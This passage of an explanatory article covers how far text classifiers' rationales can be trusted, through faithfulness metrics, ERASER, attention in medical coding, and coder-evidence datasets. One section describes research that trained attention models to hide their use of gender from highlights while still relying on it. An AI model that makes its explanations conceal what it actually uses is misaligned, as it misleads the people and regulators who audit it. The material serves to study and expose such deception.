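# Text classifiers that show their rationales, and how far the rationales can be trusted

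## What a rationale is and what it might show

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a film review, true or false for a factual claim, or a diagnosis code for a hospital note. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and a person cannot easily see why a network produced a given label. Some classifiers therefore also output a selection of words or sentences from the input that supposedly support the label. Researchers call this selection a rationale.

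Take a short invented film review:

> The plot drags, **but** the acting is **superb** and I **enjoyed** every minute.

A classifier labels the review positive, with a probability of 0.90, and marks the three words in bold as its rationale. A person who also considers the review positive marks "superb", "enjoyed", "every" and "minute". The two selections overlap and both look reasonable, but it is less clear what the bold words show about how the classifier arrived at "positive".

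Software first splits the review into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. This review has fifteen tokens if every word and punctuation mark counts as one. A network called an encoder then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its surroundings, so "drags" gets one vector in a complaint about a plot and another in a sentence about a fishing net. A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per token, with a one for each token in the rationale. The classifier's mask for the review is 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0. If the text is x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and the mask is z = (z₁, …, zₙ), the rationale r consists of the tokens xₜ for which zₜ = 1.

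Many systems divide the work between two networks, a selector that produces the mask and a predictor that produces the label. Their names vary confusingly between papers. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) calls the selector a generator and the predictor an encoder, while *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) calls the selector an encoder and the predictor a decoder.

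Rationales of this kind are extractive, meaning that they consist of words from the input, whereas a free-text explanation is newly written. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, illustrates the difference with a pair of sentences labelled "contradiction". In one, a white race dog runs on a track, and in the other he runs around his yard. An annotator can highlight words in the two sentences or write, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." The written explanation supplies the world knowledge that connects the words to the label. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) point out in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* that a highlight cannot do this, because it shows only which parts of the input are important.

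Extractive rationales, however, are easier to check than free-text ones, because an experimenter can compare them with the words a person marked, or delete them from the text and run the model again. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) studied extractive rationales partly because methods for evaluating free text are less mature. Some researchers call extractive rationales "highlights". Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg have argued that the word "rationale" wrongly suggests that the model has human-like intentions.

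### From annotators' marks to model outputs

Rationales began as a way to get more information from human annotators. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) reasoned that anyone who labels a film review has already found some evidence for the label and could highlight it without much extra effort. They asked annotators to highlight words and phrases that showed why someone should or should not see the film, but not to go out of their way to mark everything. One author marked 1,800 reviews, averaging between eight and nine phrases per review.

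The classifier in this experiment was a support vector machine, which learns a weight for each word in its vocabulary and adds up the weights of the words present. Zaidan and colleagues made "contrast examples" by deleting one highlighted phrase at a time. Let x be the vector of word features for a positive review, v the vector for the same review with a phrase deleted, and w the learned weights. Training then pushed the classifier toward satisfying

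w · x − w · v ≥ µ,

where µ is a margin that the experimenters set. In other words, the classifier should be more confident about the full review than about the review with some of its evidence gone. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on unseen reviews rose from 88.5 to 92.2 percent, and highlighting only half of the training reviews already brought it to 91.7. For three of the four annotators, labeling and highlighting together took roughly twice as long as labeling alone.

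These rationales recorded a person's reasons, and the trained classifier returned only a label. Lei and colleagues instead trained a model on labels, without human rationales, to select text that was short, coherent and sufficient for the prediction. When a beer review gives five stars for appearance, for example, the model should return the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Since then, "rationale" has meant both a record of what a person found convincing and an output of a network, and it is easy to read the network's output as if it were a record of a person's reasons.

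There are now several ways of getting a rationale out of a model:

- An attention model computes its label from a weighted average of the token vectors, and the tokens with the largest weights, called attention weights, serve as the rationale.
- A select-then-predict model, such as that of Lei and colleagues, passes only the selected tokens to the predictor.
- A multi-task model has one shared encoder and two outputs, a label and a rationale, and learns both from texts that people have labeled and highlighted.
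- A large language model can follow a written instruction to quote the words that support its answer, which makes the quotation a self-explanation.
- Post-hoc attribution scores the tokens after training is over, for instance by calculating how strongly the output responds to small changes in each token's vector (gradient methods), or by hiding random subsets of tokens and fitting a simple linear model to the resulting outputs (LIME).

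The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists other families of post-hoc methods. Perturbation methods delete or replace one token at a time and record the change in the output. Shapley methods estimate a token's contribution across many combinations of the other tokens.

Attention and post-hoc attribution give each token a score, so the experimenter has to choose a cut-off to turn the scores into a mask. DeYoung and colleagues keep as many top-scoring tokens as people marked on average in the same dataset.

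Different methods can also produce very different highlights for the same model. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four common post-hoc methods to one sentence and one sentiment classifier built on BERT, a widely used pretrained encoder. One method ranked the token "eastwood" as the most important in the sentence, two ranked it as the least important, and the fourth put it in the middle. Some disagreement is natural because the methods define importance differently, but a developer who suspected that the classifier associated certain names with a label would not know which highlight to believe.

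### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that many earlier papers had treated as one. Plausibility is how convincing a rationale is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction.

Film reviews are a case where the two differ. Reviewers often include a numerical rating in their text, and Bastings and colleagues cite findings that BERT classifiers trained on reviews from the Internet Movie Database largely ignore the rest of the review when a pattern such as "7 / 10" is present. Some of the evidence comes from *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020), which describes a method that edits a text until the classifier's label changes. Edits that turned reviews positive removed "4/10" and inserted "10" more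 often than expected from the frequency of those tokens, and edits that turned reviews negative removed "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". Words like "excellent" and "awful" were also among the most over-represented edits, so the classifier did not rely on ratings alone.

Suppose the running example ended with "8/10" and the classifier relied only on that rating. A rationale of "superb" and "enjoyed" would persuade almost any reader, but it would be wrong about what the classifier used. It would also encourage the reader to expect good results on reviews without ratings, where the classifier might do badly.

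A rationale can also affect a classifier's confidence yet fail to convince an expert. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in a case, and extracted rationales with two methods, MaRC and ISR. Hiding the text that MaRC had marked reduced the classifier's confidence much more than hiding text chosen by random scores. But a legal expert judged that the MaRC rationales neither supported the outcome nor were sufficient to infer it in seven cases out of ten, and the ISR rationales in nine out of ten. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". One expert and ten cases are a small basis to generalize from. Still, either the classifier depends on such fragments, which gives a lawyer good reason to distrust it, or the confidence test is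 a poor guide to what the classifier depends on.

How much an unfaithful rationale matters depends on how it is used. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation.

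Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates a much larger computation, so it loses information and will not match the computation for some inputs. One such input is enough to show that a method is not strictly faithful, but they expect every method to have them and consider looking for them unproductive. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of similar inputs. A method might be faithful enough to be useful on film reviews but not on question answering.

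Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal definition of such a scale to future work, and Sun still describes designing reliable evaluation methods as a challenge in 2026. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examined chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, and found that measured faithfulness depended heavily on the method used to measure it. The paper recommends reporting a range, such as 69.7 to 82.6 percent, instead of a single figure.

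### Three basic scores

Most experiments nonetheless report a few simple scores. For plausibility, the usual choice is token F1, which measures the overlap between the model's rationale and a human one. If M is the set of tokens that the model marked and H the set that the person marked, then

precision = |M ∩ H| / |M|

recall = |M ∩ H| / |H|

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

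In the running example, the model marked three tokens and the person marked four. Both marked "superb" and "enjoyed", so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4, and token F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A model that marked all fifteen tokens would have a recall of 1 but a precision of only 4/15, for a token F1 of about 0.42.

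The word "but" lowers the model's precision because the person did not mark it. A classifier could well have used the word, since praise that follows a "but" often decides the overall judgment, but token F1 does not measure whether it did. The score is also only an indirect measure of plausibility. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) calls it "span agreement" instead, on the grounds that overlap with human marks is not the same as how good a person judges the rationale to be.

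For faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues propose two scores that involve running the model again on altered text. Write ŷ for the label that the model predicted and p(ŷ | x) for the probability that it gives this label on the full text x. Then

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without r)

sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | r).

Without its rationale, the review reads "The plot drags, the acting is and I every minute." If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.60 on this text, comprehensiveness is 0.30. If the rationale alone, "but superb enjoyed", gets a probability of 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness suggests that the marked words influenced the prediction. Low sufficiency suggests that those words nearly reproduce the prediction on their own. A negative value for either score means the model became more confident after words were removed. Both scores use the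 label the model predicted, whether or not it is correct, so they apply equally to the model's mistakes.

Comprehensiveness tests a classifier by deleting the model's own rationale from the text. The idea comes from Zaidan and colleagues, who trained a classifier on contrast examples made by deleting human rationales. A weakness of the method is that deletion leaves broken sentences unlike those the model was trained on.

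A rationale can do well on one of these scores and badly on the other, especially when a text repeats itself. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a reviewer who calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and then refuses to "waste any more words on it". The first phrase is enough to justify a negative label, so it is a sufficient rationale on its own. It is not comprehensive, because the second phrase still implies a negative label when the first is deleted. The running example is a milder case, since the three marked words nearly suffice but the classifier still leans toward "positive" without them.

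Papers differ on whether a higher or lower sufficiency score is better, which can mislead anyone comparing them. DeYoung and colleagues define sufficiency as a drop in probability, so lower is better. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) subtracts the size of the drop from 1, so higher is better, and the 0.05 in the example would become 0.95. Namazov and colleagues also reverse the score, then rescale it.

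### The ERASER datasets

Token F1 requires texts on which people have marked rationales. The best-known collection of such texts is ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning). DeYoung and colleagues took seven existing datasets, added annotations to some, and put them all into a common format, with a text, a label and a human rationale for each example.

| Dataset | Task | Examples (rounded) | Average tokens per text | Share of text in human rationales (training set) |
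|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a medical trial reports that a treatment increased, decreased or did not significantly change an outcome | 9,900 | 4,761 | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 10,700 | 3,583 | 6.6% |
| Movie Reviews | Label a review positive or negative | 2,000 | 774 | 9.4% |
| FEVER | Decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 110,000 | 327 | 20.0% |
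| MultiRC | Decide whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true | 32,000 | 303 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question that needs common sense | 10,900 | 28 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 569,000 | 16 | 27.3% |

Movie Reviews is the collection that Zaidan and colleagues annotated. Its rationales are phrases, about eight tokens long on average, whereas those in FEVER and MultiRC are whole sentences. The average review is longer than the 512 tokens that BERT can process at once. DeYoung and colleagues removed FEVER's third label, which was for claims that the available text could not settle. The questions in MultiRC require information from several sentences, so a good rationale must combine text from different parts of the passage.

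Some human rationales are more complete than others. The original guidelines for Movie Reviews did not ask annotators to mark all the supporting text, so DeYoung and colleagues hired two people to do this for the 200 test reviews. They also provide 50 exhaustively marked validation reviews, in which rationales make up 19.1 percent of the text, compared with 7.5 percent in the validation reviews with the original marks. A model that marks 10 percent of every review therefore marks too much by the original standard and too little by the exhaustive one.

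## Attention weights as rationales: CAML and medical coding

Unlike the examples in ERASER, which each have a single label, a text in medical coding needs many labels, chosen from thousands. When a patient leaves hospital, a professional coder reads the record and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which has a code for every diagnosis and procedure. Hospitals use these codes for billing. A coder who reviews a program's suggestions wants to see which passage supports each one, because the record is long and most of it is irrelevant to any given code.

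In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) built CAML (Convolutional Attention for Multi-Label classification), an attention model for this task. They used discharge summaries, which condense a patient's stay into one document, from MIMIC-III, an open-access database of intensive care records from one hospital. The 47,724 summaries in their training set average 1,485 tokens and about 16 codes each, and 8,922 different codes occur in the data. MIMIC-III records which codes the hospital assigned but not which words justified them, so CAML had no human rationales to learn from.

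### How CAML computes a code and its snippet

CAML makes a separate yes-or-no decision about every code, but all the decisions start from the same encoding of the text.

1. **Word vectors.** Each word becomes a vector of 100 numbers, so a document of N words becomes x₁, …, x_N. CAML cuts documents off after 2,500 tokens.

2. **Convolution.** A filter slides along the text and combines k neighbouring word vectors into one new vector:

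   hₙ = g(W * xₙ:ₙ₊ₖ₋₁ + b)

Here W and b are learned, * denotes convolution, and g is a nonlinear function. In the tuned model, k is 10 and each hₙ has 50 numbers. The vectors h₁, …, h_N form the columns of a matrix H.

3. **Attention.** Every code ℓ has its own learned vector u_ℓ. Multiplying it with each hₙ gives a score for each position, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

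   α_ℓ = softmax(Hᵀu_ℓ), or for a single position, α_ℓ,ₙ = exp(u_ℓ · hₙ) / Σₘ exp(u_ℓ · hₘ)

4. **Weighted sum.** The attention weights combine the position vectors into one document vector per code:

   v_ℓ = Σₙ α_ℓ,ₙ hₙ

5. **Output.** A second learned vector β_ℓ and a number b_ℓ turn the document vector into a probability, where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ):

   ŷ_ℓ = σ(β_ℓ · v_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training pushes ŷ_ℓ toward 1 for the codes the hospital assigned and toward 0 for the rest. To explain a code, Mullenbach and colleagues find the position with the largest attention weight and read off the words there.

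An invented example shows how two codes can draw on different words of the same text. Suppose the text is "known hypertension mild asthma", each hₙ has two numbers, and the filter is one word wide. The code for hypertension has u = (1, 0) and the code for asthma has u = (0, 1).

| Word | hₙ | Weight for the hypertension code | Weight for the asthma code |
|---|---|---|---|
| known | (0, 0) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
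| hypertension | (3, 0) | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| mild | (0, 1) | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| asthma | (0, 3) | 0.04 | 0.81 |

For the hypertension code, the four scores are 0, 3, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 1, 20.1, 1 and 1, so "hypertension" gets a weight of 20.1 / 23.1, or 0.87. The document vector is (2.61, 0.17) for the hypertension code and (0.12, 2.54) for the asthma code. If β is (2, 0) for hypertension and (0, 2) for asthma, and b is −3 for both, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.89. CAML would assign both codes and show a different word for each.

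The same equations also show why an attention weight is not the same thing as a word's influence. Putting the weighted sum into the output formula gives

β_ℓ · v_ℓ + b_ℓ = b_ℓ + Σₙ α_ℓ,ₙ (β_ℓ · hₙ).

Each position therefore contributes its attention weight multiplied by β_ℓ · hₙ, but the snippet depends only on the weight. If β for the hypertension code were (−2, 0) instead, the word "hypertension" would keep its weight of 0.87 but count heavily against the code, and the probability would fall below 0.001. Since the weights always add up to 1, every code also has a highest-weighted passage, even a code for which the text contains no evidence.

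As a classifier, CAML was the best of its time. Its micro-F1 on the full set of codes was 0.539, compared with 0.419 for a similar convolutional network without attention and 0.272 for logistic regression on word counts. Micro-F1 pools the decisions about all documents and codes before computing precision and recall, so common codes dominate it. Macro-F1, which weights every code equally, was only 0.088. Mullenbach and colleagues point out that a system that handled the 500 most common codes perfectly and ignored all others would score 0.842 on micro-F1 and 0.052 on macro-F1.

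### What one physician thought of the snippets

Mullenbach and colleagues then asked a physician to judge the explanations for a random sample of 100 predicted codes. For each code, the physician saw its description and four snippets, but not which method had produced each snippet. Each snippet contained the four words that the method ranked highest and five words of context on either side. The physician selected every snippet that adequately explained the presence of the code and could mark some as "highly informative".

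Three of the methods used a trained classifier: CAML, logistic regression, and the convolutional network without attention. For logistic regression, the snippet was the four-word sequence whose coefficients had the highest sum. The fourth method used no classifier. It compared each four-word sequence with the official description of the code and returned the most similar one, giving rarer words more importance.

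| Method | Informative (of 100) | Highly informative (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| CAML | 46 | 22 |
| Matching with the code description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

For the code "aneurysm of other visceral artery", CAML and logistic regression returned the same passage, about the embolization of a pseudoaneurysm in a branch of the hepatic artery, and the physician accepted it. For "systolic heart failure, unspecified", CAML returned a passage about a leaking mitral valve, which the physician did not select. Logistic regression returned "systolic dysfunction", which the physician marked as highly informative.

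CAML's snippets therefore satisfied a physician about as often as simple text matching did. A share of 46 in 100 has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a gap of two cases could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favored description matching, as the researchers acknowledge, because they left out cases in which no words in the summary matched the description. Such cases make up about 12 percent of all pairs of summaries and codes in the test set. Only one physician judged the snippets, so it is unknown how far another would have agreed.

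More importantly, the evaluation measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The description matcher has no access to CAML's computations, but its snippets scored as well as CAML's own, so a snippet can score highly even if it has no connection to how CAML reached its prediction.

### The dispute over attention

A year later, *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights identify the words responsible for a prediction. Most of the paper's models used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so the vector for each word can carry information from the entire text. The tasks included recognizing summaries with the code for diabetes and telling acute from chronic anemia, both using MIMIC-III data.

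They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, words with large weights should also rank high on other measures of importance, such as the gradient and the change in the output after deleting a word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the BiLSTM, the average correlation between attention and gradients was around 0.4 on the diabetes task, around 0.35 on sentiment in short film reviews, and as low as 0.07 for one class of newsgroup posts.

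Jain and Wallace also expected moving the attention to other words to change the prediction. They kept the rest of the trained network fixed and either shuffled the weights at random or searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. They often found such weights. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized the word "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", but the model's output was 0.01 in both cases. A heatmap of the alternative weights would have suggested a very different reason for the same prediction.

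The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output considerably, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes, so the prediction changes sharply when those words lose their weight. Many medical codes may be like this, so the diabetes result may be more relevant to CAML than the other results are. Jain and Wallace's main conclusions are also about recurrent encoders, while CAML uses a convolutional one.

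Sarah Wiegreffe, one of CAML's developers, and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They accepted the finding about weak correlations but objected to the experiment with alternative weights. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. An average review in their film data has 179 tokens, which the model reduces to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding another explanation does not make the original one false.

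"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed several tests a developer could run on a particular model. The simplest is to replace the learned attention weights with equal weights and retrain the model. On two news tasks this barely lowered F1, so the learned weights contributed little to performance and could hardly explain the predictions. On the diabetes task F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights did contribute there.

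Another test used the attention weights from a trained BiLSTM in a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes task, this network reached an F1 of 0.753 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.404 with equal weights. The BiLSTM's weights therefore contained useful information about which words matter for the task.

Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to imitate the original model's predictions while keeping their attention weights as different from the original's as possible. On long film reviews, one such network's weights differed by nearly the maximum possible amount, but its F1 was 0.905, about the same as the original's. When they gave its weights to the simpler network, F1 was only 0.700, worse than with equal weights. When they pushed the weights equally hard away from the original's on diabetes, the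 imitating network itself became somewhat less accurate, and its F1 fell to 0.690.

These results partly support both sides. Ordinary training tends to put weight on words that are useful for the task, so attention is far from arbitrary. But a network can predict well even when its weights are poor guides to the useful words, so accurate predictions don't guarantee that the weights are informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they caution against treating attention as the one true explanation.

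### Training a model whose attention misleads

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether a developer could hide a model's dependence on certain words. They drew up a list of "impermissible" words for each task and added a penalty to the training objective:

R = −λ log(1 − αᵀm)

Here m is a mask with ones at the impermissible words, so αᵀm is the total attention on them. λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero when these words get no attention and grows as they get more.

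One task was to decide whether a short biography described a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers strengthened this pattern by removing most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons. A normally trained BiLSTM was right 96.4 percent of the time and placed about half its attention on words that indicate gender. When those words were removed from the data, accuracy was 93.3 percent. With the penalty, attention on gender words fell below 0.01 percent, but accuracy was 96.7 percent, which the model could not have reached without using gender.

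Three graduate students then judged from highlighted biographies whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66 percent of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none of those with manipulated attention. They also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions. The manipulated highlights averaged 2.67, not far below the 3.00 for the ordinary ones. A regulator who relied on such highlights to check for discrimination could be misled in the same way.

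The manipulation did not always work. On a sentiment task where the models had to keep attention off the entire film review, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9 to about 61 percent, although BERT's stayed above 90 percent. The experiment also involved deliberate deception, which CAML's developers did not attempt. It is still relevant to models trained without that intent because of how the networks got around the penalty.

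### Why a weight on a vector is not a weight on a word

Attention weights apply to the encoder's output vectors, and in most encoders each of these vectors mixes information from several words. In the sentence "She practices medicine in Memphis", a BiLSTM's vector for "practices" can encode that the subject is "she". A model that puts all its weight on "practices" can therefore still use the pronoun, but a heatmap will highlight only the verb.

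Pruthi and colleagues demonstrated this with biographies they had labelled female or male only by their pronouns. They trained models with the penalty, then set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero. The BiLSTM still classified more than 99 percent of the biographies correctly, so information about the pronouns must have reached it through the vectors of other words. When they repeated the test with a model that applies attention directly to word vectors, without mixing them first, accuracy dropped to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

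Jain and Wallace's correlations fit this account. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that transforms each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose from about 0.4 to 0.75 on the diabetes task, and it also rose on the other tasks. Attention seems to be a better guide to the words that matter when each vector represents only one word.

Even without mixing, attention weights can mislead. Before Pruthi and colleagues set the attention to zero, the model without mixing had less than one percent of its attention on pronouns and was still right 99 percent of the time. It had learned much larger vectors for the pronouns, which made up for the small weights. In CAML's equations, a small α_ℓ,ₙ multiplied by a large β_ℓ · hₙ can still decide the outcome.

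CAML lies between these two kinds of encoder. It has a single convolution with a filter ten words wide, so each hₙ depends only on ten neighbouring words. A large weight therefore points to a short stretch of text, but it does not show which of the ten words mattered. Later coding models do not have this limit. PLM-ICD, a widely used model from 2022, builds on a pretrained transformer, the same type of network as BERT, and a transformer's vector for one token can contain information from distant tokens.

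One response is to combine each attention weight with the gradient for the same position, as Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith tried in 2019. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that they removed tokens in order of importance to see how quickly the model's decision changed, and that the combined ranking predicted importance better than attention alone. Researchers in medical coding later took up the same idea.

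### Checking the models against coders' evidence

For several years after CAML, researchers could not measure how well a coding model's rationales matched those of human coders, because no public dataset recorded the coders' evidence. Instead, they showed examples that looked reasonable or asked experts for ratings. Kim and Deng (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, concluded that, given the state of explanation methods, even a system that assigned codes more accurately than human coders still needed professional coders to work with it.

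In *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) filled the gap by paying professional coders to code part of MIMIC-III again and highlight their evidence. One team marked 3,934 passages in 302 inpatient records, just enough to justify each code. Another team, which specialized in billing for physicians' services, tried to find all the evidence and marked 5,563 passages in 52 of the same records. The passages average about two tokens, much shorter than CAML's snippets.

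Coders often disagreed about what to highlight. Before the main work began, two coders in each team independently annotated the same three records. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.53 for the inpatient team and 0.24 for the other. Often they had marked the same statement in different places, or only one of them had annotated codes that are not essential for billing. After they discussed these differences, agreement rose above 0.95. The coders could therefore accept each other's choices, but the earlier figures are a better indication of what a single coder would mark independently.

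Cheng and colleagues scored CAML's attention against the inpatient coders' evidence. Over three training runs that differed only in their random starting values, its token F1 averaged 21.4 out of 100. The standard deviation was 12.0 because one run did much better than the other two. Retraining CAML could therefore give a developer a very different impression of its highlights. EffectiveCAN, a later convolutional model with several layers, scored 36.2 with little variation, and 43.0 when its attention was also trained on the coders' evidence.

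In some respects, these scores understate how useful the highlights are. The inpatient coders marked only enough evidence to support each code, so a model gets no credit for highlighting an equally good mention elsewhere in the summary. When Cheng and colleagues ignored the position of the words, EffectiveCAN's score rose from 36.2 to 47.7. Many errors were also partial matches. For example, the evidence-trained model highlighted "peptic" where the coder had marked "peptic ulcer disease". In a sample of 50 passages, this model matched 30 of 33 single-word passages exactly but only 3 of 17 longer ones.

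MDACE also revealed problems with the labels that CAML and its successors learn from. The new coders confirmed only 45 percent of the original codes in the inpatient records. Coding standards may have changed, and more than a third of the records lacked the surgeon's notes that coders need to justify a procedure code. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, had already found that the most common codes in MIMIC-III were missing from up to 35 percent of the cases where they belonged. When a code's real justification is in a missing document, a model can learn to predict the code only from indirect clues in the summary. Its attention weights still add up to 1, so it will highlight some of the summary even if nothing there justifies the code.

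The reported accuracy of coding models needed checking too. A 2023 replication study by Joakim Edin and colleagues found flaws in several earlier papers, including poor splits between training and test data. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) cites this study and describes the leading models as similar in performance and weak on rare codes.

In a further paper, *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (2024), Edin, Maistro and colleagues tried to obtain good explanations without training on human evidence. They introduced AttInGrad, which multiplies each token's attention weight by a gradient-based score for the same token. They also trained the classifiers to be robust, for instance by penalizing large gradients, so that irrelevant tokens would have less influence. They report that the combination produced explanations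 as good as or better than those of a model trained on human evidence. AttInGrad's explanations were also more plausible and more faithful than those of the other gradient-based and perturbation-based methods they compared. Beckh and colleagues note that human evidence still played a small part, because Edin and colleagues used it to set the score above which a token counts as part of the rationale.

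Beckh and colleagues examined these models' rationales in more detail, using 61 discharge summaries with 586 passages that humans had marked as evidence. The best model marked at least one of the coder's tokens in roughly 80 percent of cases, but exact matches were much less common. For the cases with no overlap, the researchers compared the wording and judged that about half of the model's rationales meant the same as the coder's, which can happen, for example, when a diagnosis appears twice in a summary. Such a system would probably help a coder who only needs to be led to the right part of the document.

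Some of the mismatches may show what the models have learned. For hypertension, a model marked "ACE", which refers to a class of blood pressure drugs, and for shingles it marked "acyclovir", an antiviral drug. For depression it marked "anxiety" as well as "depression". A coder would reject the drugs and "anxiety" as evidence, because a drug can have several uses and anxiety is a different condition. But drugs and diagnoses occur together so often that a classifier may well have learned to use one to predict the other. If so, the highlight on "acyclovir" is faithful, and it shows the coder that the model might assign the shingles code to a patient who takes the drug for another reason.

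### Language models that cite evidence for codes

Recent systems use large language models, which can write out the supporting text with each code. *Code Like Humans* (2025) describes a system of cooperating language-model agents and evaluates it on MDACE, because that dataset links codes to evidence that people have verified.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *From Documents to Spans*, trained a fairly small, eight-billion-parameter language model to write a piece of evidence and then the code that follows from it. They trained it first on 200,000 short passages paired with codes, and then on only 248 full documents with evidence marked. With about 70,000 possible codes, it reached a micro-F1 of 57.2 on MDACE, compared with 54.8 for PLM-ICD and 46.0 for *Code Like Humans* running on OpenAI's GPT-5. On a set of outpatient records, it scored 67.3, PLM-ICD 21.0 and *Code Like Humans* 57.2.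 These figures are not comparable with CAML's 0.539, which comes from different records and an older version of the ICD.

Writing the evidence seems to improve accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same language model on about 120,000 full documents, adding machine-written evidence to the training data raised its micro-F1 on MDACE from 47.0 to 55.7. The model may use the evidence it writes to choose the code, or the evidence may simply have taught it which phrases go with which codes, so that it could then recognize the codes directly from the document. The model still has access to the whole document when it writes each code, and nothing forces it to rely on the passage it has just quoted. Zhang and colleagues report that the quoted evidence agrees closely with human annotations, but testing whether the codes depend on it would require changing the evidence and checking whether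 the codes change too.

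## Selecting text before classifying it, with labels as the only training signal

The predictor in a select-then-predict model receives only the selected text, whereas a language model that quotes its evidence can also draw on the rest of the document. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) still describes Lei and colleagues' 2016 design as the standard framework for extracting rationales.

### One loss for both networks

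Most of the 2016 experiments used beer reviews whose writers had also rated aspects such as appearance and smell from 0 to 5 stars. The selector is a recurrent network that reads the review in both directions and gives each word a probability of selection. The mask z is a random draw from these probabilities. One version of the selector decides on each word independently, while another also takes into account the words already selected, which makes it easier to pick out whole phrases. The predictor is a separate recurrent network that maps the selected words to a rating ỹ between 0 and 1.

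If y is the true rating, the cost of a mask is

cost(z, x, y) = (ỹ − y)² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the prediction error. The second grows with the number of selected words, and the third counts how often the mask switches between 0 and 1, so it is large when the selected words are scattered. Lei and colleagues tried values of λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and set λ₂ to twice λ₁.

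The mask from the running example selects three isolated words, "but", "superb" and "enjoyed", so it switches six times. With λ₁ = 0.0003, the two penalties add up to 0.0045. For three adjacent words in the middle of the review, the mask would switch only twice and the penalties would add up to 0.0021. A good predictor that read entire beer reviews had an average squared error of about 0.009, so the penalties are large enough to influence the selection. Selecting a fourth word next to the three adjacent ones would add 0.0003, so it would lower the total loss only if it reduced the squared error by more than that.

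Because the mask is random, training minimizes the average cost over possible masks. With θₛ and θₚ for the parameters of the selector and predictor, the objective is

min over θₛ, θₚ of Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_z∼p(z|x) [cost(z, x, y)]

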